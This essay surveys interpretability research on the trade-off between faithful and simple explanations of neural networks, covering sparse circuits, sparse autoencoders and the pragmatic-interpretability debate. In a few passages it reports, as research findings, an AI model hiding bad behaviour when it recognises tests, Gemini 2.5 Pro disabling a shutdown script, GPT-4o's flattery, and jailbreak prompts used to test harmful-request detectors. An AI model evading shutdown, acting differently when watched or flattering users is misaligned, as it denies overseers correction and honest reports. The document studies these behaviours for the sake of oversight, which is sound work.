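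For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur first. People may find the head more intuitive, but "fur" is just as much a human concept. If FACE's ranking is correct, the more faithful explanation here is somewhat less plausible but just as rich.

The evidence for FACE is not very strong. FACE is trained to lower KL, so its low KL is unsurprising. The other evidence comes from tests that delete and restore concepts. FACE did well on these, for instance raising the deletion score from 0.752 to 0.891 on one network. But Kumar and Ahuja reject this kind of test because removing a concept, like deleting words, can leave the network in an unnatural state, and they didn't include FACE in their own benchmark. Bhusal and colleagues also ran no user study, so people may find the new concepts harder to recognise than the old ones.

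### Adding detail to a description

Descriptions in words can be unfaithful because they are too vague. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) describes formulas that a program fitted to data, adding detail to each description until it is accurate. Formulas are much easier to explain than networks because they already consist of named variables and a few operations.

One copy of the language model Llama 3 8B described the formula in words. Another copy read only the description and tried to write the formula down. A description passed if the two formulas differed by no more than 2 per cent of the data's standard deviation on any of 200 inputs. If it failed, the first copy wrote a new description at the next level:

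| Level | What the description should contain | Share of successful runs that ended here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The overall trend | 4.8% |
| 1 | Each term and the direction of its effect | 63.3% |
| 2 | The relative size of the effects | 15.7% |
| 3 | Curved effects and interactions | 11.0% |
| 4 | A full interpretation, term by term | 5.2% |

Eventually, 84 per cent of 250 runs passed. Mayrhuber and colleagues call the levels "progressively richer semantic descriptions", and on their account an explanation can become both richer and more faithful.

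The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because every new level is also another attempt. A description might pass at level 2 because the model got lucky on the second or third attempt. On four of the five datasets, the level needed varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas. The formula's complexity correlated only weakly with the level needed (0.28).

The success rate at level 1 is also suspicious, because knowing that one variable raises the result and another lowers it isn't enough to recover a formula to within 2 per cent. Many descriptions must have included exact numbers or operations that the level didn't require, unless the second copy guessed them. The levels are therefore a poor guide to how rich the descriptions were. The study does show that a description in ordinary language can be precise enough to check, at least for formulas with up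 to 17 elements.

### Changing the network instead

If a network is too complicated for a simple explanation to be faithful, developers can try to train a simpler network. Mehrpanah and colleagues did this for gradient heat maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel. These maps look grainy for networks that use ReLU, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, produce a smoother map, but one that is further from the network's actual gradient.

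The researchers measured complexity by the average spatial frequency of the map, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the strength of the pattern at frequency ω. They then estimated unfaithfulness, which they call the explanation gap, by how far a method's EF is from that of the plain gradient. They compared a ReLU network with one that used a smoothed version of the function, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), with β = 0.9. The figures are multiplied by 10,000:

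| Heat map | ReLU network: complexity | Gap | Smoothed network: complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

For the ReLU network, simpler maps had larger gaps. But the smoothed network's plain gradient was simpler than any of the ReLU network's maps and had no gap. The trade-off therefore depends on both the network and the explanation method. The smoothed networks took longer to train, and the researchers stopped training at a set accuracy to keep the comparison fair.

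However, the gap is a very limited measure of faithfulness. It is zero for the plain gradient by definition. It also does not depend on where the highlights are, so moving the whole pattern from the dog to the background would leave EF unchanged. A smooth heat map is still only a set of marked pixels, so the study is about simplicity and provides little evidence about richness.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made a more radical change that does produce richer explanations. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

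For each of 20 simple coding tasks, researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a typical probability of 86 per cent. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. This explanation covers the whole circuit and gives its concepts, wiring and algorithm.

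Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this is right, a long list should lower the average and make the model close too few brackets. The researchers derived this prediction from the small circuit, but the full model also made the mistake, as did ordinary models of similar capability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. When Gao and colleagues made a model of fixed size sparser, its circuits became smaller but it predicted code less well. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

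The small circuits may also be less faithful than they first seemed. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. He then searched for a circuit that would perform a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. So the search can assemble a working circuit for a task the model never learned.

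In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Some neurons also had different meanings in the circuit and in the full model.

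Drori blames the search for small circuits, rather than sparse training. He deleted nodes by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average value. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but then even the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would have needed about 100 nodes. That is a trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness, though it may be specific to this search method. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing their circuits badly damaged performance, and they too said that full confidence would require a stricter test, such as causal scrubbing. The bracket prediction is better evidence for their account because they tested it on the full model.

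Several projects aim to bring the benefits of sparse models to ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between their internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites an ordinary model's own weights in a sparse form, so it doesn't need a separate sparse model. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary neurons already give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a much larger share of individual weights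 in sparse models than in ordinary ones, which suggests that sparse training still helps.

### Which claim the evidence supports

The claim about methods has the best support. Concept-based explanations get the probabilities wrong, and searches for small circuits can find the wrong mechanism. Even when a sparse autoencoder recovers most of a model's loss, the remaining performance can match that of a model trained with a small fraction of the compute. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that training a transcoder can reward a false account of the model. Leo Gao, who is optimistic about this research, says in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise.

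Simplifying an explanation loses information, and compact proofs show that it also weakens the guarantees the explanation can support. But a simple explanation can still be true, and a richer one doesn't have to be less faithful. Wu and colleagues' account, for example, was both richer and easier to verify than earlier ones.

The translation claim is false as a general rule. "The larger number" and "the type of quotation mark" are human concepts, and they seem to describe what some small networks do. The claim could still be true of many large networks. Researchers chose the small networks' tasks partly because people already understand them, and the non-linear representation dilemma shows that a flexible enough translation can easily fit concepts to a network that doesn't use them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

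## Which criterion should come first, and for what purpose?

Nobody has an account of a large language model that is both fully faithful and easy to understand, so researchers have to decide which shortcoming to accept. They also disagree about whether to judge an explanation by its truth or by what people can do with it.

### Faithfulness first

After presenting his absolute-value toy model, Olah divides the common complaints about transcoders and sparse autoencoders into those about mechanistic faithfulness and those about simplicity, where the replacement may describe the right mechanism clumsily. He worries more about faithfulness, because researchers can use any faithful explanation to learn true things. He considers a lack of simplicity only "a tax on how hard it will be to understand things".

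For example, suppose a network represents the angle of a curve as one continuous quantity, and an autoencoder splits it into forty features, each for a narrow range of angles. The description is accurate, but the reader has to notice that the forty features belong together. A patient reader can make up for a clumsy explanation like this one, but may not realize when an explanation is false and needs correcting.

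*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says explanations should be faithful, legible and broad enough to hold beyond the examples researchers used to find them. It says any two of these qualities are insufficient without the third, but calls only faithfulness "non-negotiable".

This ordering works well for choosing between a true explanation and a false one. It helps much less when every candidate is partly false, which is normal for large networks. Suppose one account is right about 95 per cent of a computation and takes a month to read, while another is right about 80 per cent and takes an hour. Olah says that faithfulness is probably a spectrum, but he doesn't say how much faithfulness a reader should give up for a simpler account. A faithful account can also be too complex to understand, as a printout of all the weights is.

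### Asking for both

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. He compares such understanding to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers inspect a program while it runs. Programmers without one add commands that print a few values at a time, and can easily form a misleading picture. With a debugger, they notice wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao thinks this matters most when a model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example when nobody can tell whether it is secretly working against its developers.

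He also argues that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

Gao proposes measuring progress on both criteria. Researchers would test feature descriptions the way Paulo and Belrose did, and test circuits with causal scrubbing or a stricter method. In both tests, the model should perform as well as it normally does. Gao's best results come from weight-sparse transformers.

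The commenter who argued that nobody could hold all of a model's detail in mind also considered whether researchers could settle for answers that are not certain but are much more reliable than those from easier methods. The commenter had become less optimistic about this too, partly because models contain backup parts that take over when others fail. It is also unclear how a goal this modest differs from the pragmatic approach.

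Another commenter replied that shallow methods can achieve less, at best, than deeper ones. If developers use an internal warning signal to decide which models to keep, they favor models that have the problem but don't trigger the signal. A deeper understanding might let them correct the problem at its source. That is a good reason to want full understanding, but it doesn't show that anyone can achieve it.

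### Judging explanations by results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so nobody can check an autoencoder's features against one. The team therefore asked whether autoencoders helped with a task that other people cared about, detecting harmful requests to a chat model.

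They trained simple detectors on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 requests of different kinds. Some harmful requests came with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous question. The detectors differed in what they could read:

| What the detector reads | Result |
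|---|---|
| All the activity at one layer | Nearly perfect, even on new kinds of requests |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not even fit the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar kinds of requests, distinctly worse on new kinds |
| The autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activity | Significantly worse than the original activity on new kinds |

The last row suggests that the autoencoder loses information the task needs, which is a failure of coverage. The results for one and 20 features are harder to interpret. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case an autoencoder without a feature for it could be describing the model correctly. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say the result counts against autoencoders as a practical tool whatever the cause.

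The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data. The harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have learned these differences instead of harmfulness. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods did about as well at spotting poor data.

In December 2025, members of the team turned this experience into a general approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They regret having spent much of 2024 trying to reconstruct activity more accurately with few features. They couldn't tell from better scores what anyone could do with the autoencoders. They now recommend proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a more distant goal.

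Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of bad behaviour in the company's existing tests had fallen to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This required far less than a full account of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simpler method.

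Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would judge research by whether it leads to decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. They add that a practical application is evidence that a finding is real and not an artefact of the analysis. An application does provide some evidence, but a method can work for reasons other than those its inventors give, as the random highlights do in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

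Critics think the pragmatic approach will crowd out research aimed at understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods that look inside a model need more resources but have to compete with less demanding methods that don't. The research that survives is then the research that won this comparison, which may not be the research that taught people the most. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories.

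The team agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science, but expects too many to choose it because they find it appealing. The team also says a proxy task can test understanding directly. For instance, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another group to find it.

But Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in proxy tasks. A lie detector that only catches thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and still miss real deception. To find out whether a detector has this flaw, researchers need to know what it responds to, which is a question about faithfulness. The pragmatists therefore still need true explanations, even though they have given up on explaining everything.

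Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models, but now gives more attention to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. If developers can't rely on a model's written reasoning, they have to monitor its internal activity, and how well that works depends on how well they interpret the activity.

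### Doubts that a short, true account exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can explain a large model briefly and faithfully. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, the model would probably not need to be so large. A summary can describe the main patterns, but it leaves out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie.

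Their article, on the website AI Frontiers, also lists disappointments. Some heat maps hardly changed when researchers randomised layers of the network the maps were supposed to explain. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to a different kind in another dataset. A months-long study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, found neurons involved in one task, but those neurons explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

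An older post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that running a complex system is generally the most efficient way to predict what it will do. It suggests that only coarse descriptions have a realistic chance of making reliable predictions in new situations.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on understanding those. The paper also cites improvements that came from studying how networks work. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model.

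Potts is right that networks are unusually easy to study, since researchers can record every internal value and repeat any experiment. That makes explanations easier to test, but it doesn't guarantee that a short one exists. Size alone doesn't show that a network lacks a short explanation, because a network can have many more weights than its task needs. The network that adds numbers on a clock, for example, has a short explanation. A language model also stores far more facts than a paragraph could list, but a paragraph could still describe how the model looks up a fact. The number of facts therefore rules out a brief account of everything the model does, but not brief accounts of particular mechanisms.

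The list of disappointments is a better reason for caution. It mostly shows that explanations can look meaningful but be false, which is also Olah's reason for putting faithfulness first. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across many neurons and use them to control models, rather than build up from single neurons and circuits. Anyone who claims that such a pattern represents honesty still needs evidence for it.

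Potts concedes that he has no success story for interpretability in AI safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used its internal mechanisms to find the cause or fix the problem. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published later that year, comes closer to being a success story.

The argument was still going on in October 2026, when Newsroom America summarised a report on a 26,000-word post by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that networks may be easier to understand than people thought. Other researchers responded with both praise and scepticism.

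### What different uses need

Part of the disagreement comes from people having different uses in mind. These are rough requirements for four of them:

| Use | What must be true | What the reader must be able to understand | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The cause of the fault | Enough to suggest a repair | The fault |
| Auditing for hidden behaviour | The mechanism, including on unusual inputs | Enough to recognise a harmful aim | As much of the model as possible |
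| Informing a person affected by a decision | The reasons that decided the case | The reasons, in everyday terms | The reasons that mattered in this case |
| Learning about the world | The mechanism, and its match with the phenomenon | The mechanism, in the terms of the science | The part under study |

### Debugging and auditing

Debugging needs the least complete explanation, because developers can try the repair and see whether it works. In one of the Google DeepMind team's cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

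Developers need explanations they can act on. Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a finding too obscure to help anyone fix a fault.

An audit for hidden behaviour may aim to find evidence of a hidden goal or to show that the model has none. A partial and approximate explanation may be enough for the first aim, because auditors can follow it up with other tests. For the second, they would need to account for nearly everything the model does, since a hidden goal could be in the part they left out. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, which fits the second aim, while the pragmatists' view that a decent approximation may be enough fits the first.

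Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, would use explanations to evaluate models alongside ordinary tests of their outputs. They set three standards, each with its own purpose:

- Claims must be falsifiable, so that developers can confirm the cause of a known fault before they repair it.
- Claims must be reproducible, so that evaluators can detect a faulty mechanism behind an output that looks fine.
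- Claims must be predictive, so that evaluators can anticipate failures that nobody has seen yet.

One of their examples is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose evaluators find a neuron that causes this choice, but in their data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might detect men, which would not. Both interpretations would fit any number of similar sentences. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish them, because the neuron should be active only if it detects men.

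Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. Probes do best, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and attention weights fail on all three. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements of whole families, so a particular study could do better or worse.

They also suggest that interpretations that hold up under changes to the data are generally faithful, but reproducibility is a weaker guarantee than that. Training rewarded the false feature in Olah's toy model, so other transcoders trained on the same data might well learn it too. Prediction is a stricter standard because it can expose an error even when every repetition produces it.

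### Informing a person affected by a decision

Someone who has been refused a loan has little use for a circuit diagram, and any explanation short enough to read will leave things out. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for what an explanation may omit. It can skip computational steps or minor factors as long as everything it says is true of the system. It can also describe the decision more coarsely if it keeps the structure that matters to it and makes clear that it is an approximation. It must never give reasons that the system's decision doesn't support.

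Suppose a lender's model refused an application mainly because of high debt, with small contributions from ten other factors. The explanation "Your debt was the main reason, and some smaller factors also counted" would be acceptable. If income made no difference, "Your income was too low" would be unacceptable, even if it sounded plausible. On this view, simplification reduces an explanation's coverage but not its faithfulness. Meske and colleagues would allow less simplification and require stricter checks when more is at stake, as in medicine.

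The rule is sensible, but it depends on someone deciding which structure matters. Its proponents leave this to experts in the field and the organisation that uses the system, but an organisation such as a lender might prefer to omit reasons that applicants could challenge. The credit-notice case shows that the decision can also be difficult for people acting in good faith, because factors that interact may look minor when considered one at a time.

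Meske and colleagues also interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, who wanted concrete help with their tasks and showed no interest in how algorithms work. This supports using everyday language for people like them, but the sample is very small, and someone contesting a refusal may want to know much more about the algorithm.

### Learning about the world

Scientists also explain networks to learn about the things the networks predict. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in a 2025 essay that AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but people often can't understand the patterns it finds. He hopes interpretability can turn these patterns into biological insight.

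Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation isn't enough for this, even if the model's predictions are perfect. They describe a chain with two links:

phenomenon f ← model h* ← explanation g*

Each arrow means "approximates". Reliability measures whether the model's predictions match what happens in the world, and faithfulness measures whether the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. Three cases develop the argument.

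DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection in chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. Swapping these markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches, so the heat maps accurately reflected what the networks used. But the markers have nothing to do with the disease, and they helped only because the images of infected and healthy patients came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

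In the second case, the misleading clue works everywhere that researchers can test. Suppose sick patients always lie differently on the X-ray table. A model that relies on their position then makes the same predictions as one that relies on signs of the disease, so ordinary testing can't tell the two models apart. An X-ray of a sick patient lying like a healthy one could, but researchers would have to create that case using what they know about the disease.

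In the third case, the model has no misleading clue and gives the right answer for every possible input, but it uses different steps from those in nature. For example, suppose a natural process multiplies two quantities that can only be 0 or 1. The one-node network predicts every outcome correctly without multiplying them. A faithful explanation of the network's steps is true of the network but does not describe the natural process.

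Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can at most suggest how a phenomenon might work. Even to count as a serious hypothesis, the explanation needs support from existing theory, similar systems that scientists already understand, or experiments on the phenomenon.

One reply is that scientists could build their causal knowledge into the model, so that it has to share the phenomenon's structure. A faithful explanation would then describe that structure correctly, but only because the scientists had put it there. Even then, the model could carry out each step in its own way.

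The argument is convincing for claims about inner mechanisms. It is weaker for claims about what would happen if someone changed an input, which Oh and Jin also count as part of a phenomenon's structure. A model that correctly predicts the result of every possible experiment gets those claims right, whatever its internal steps. Scientists would still need to know that its record of correct predictions came from experiments and not just from observation, and they cannot learn that from the model or its explanation.
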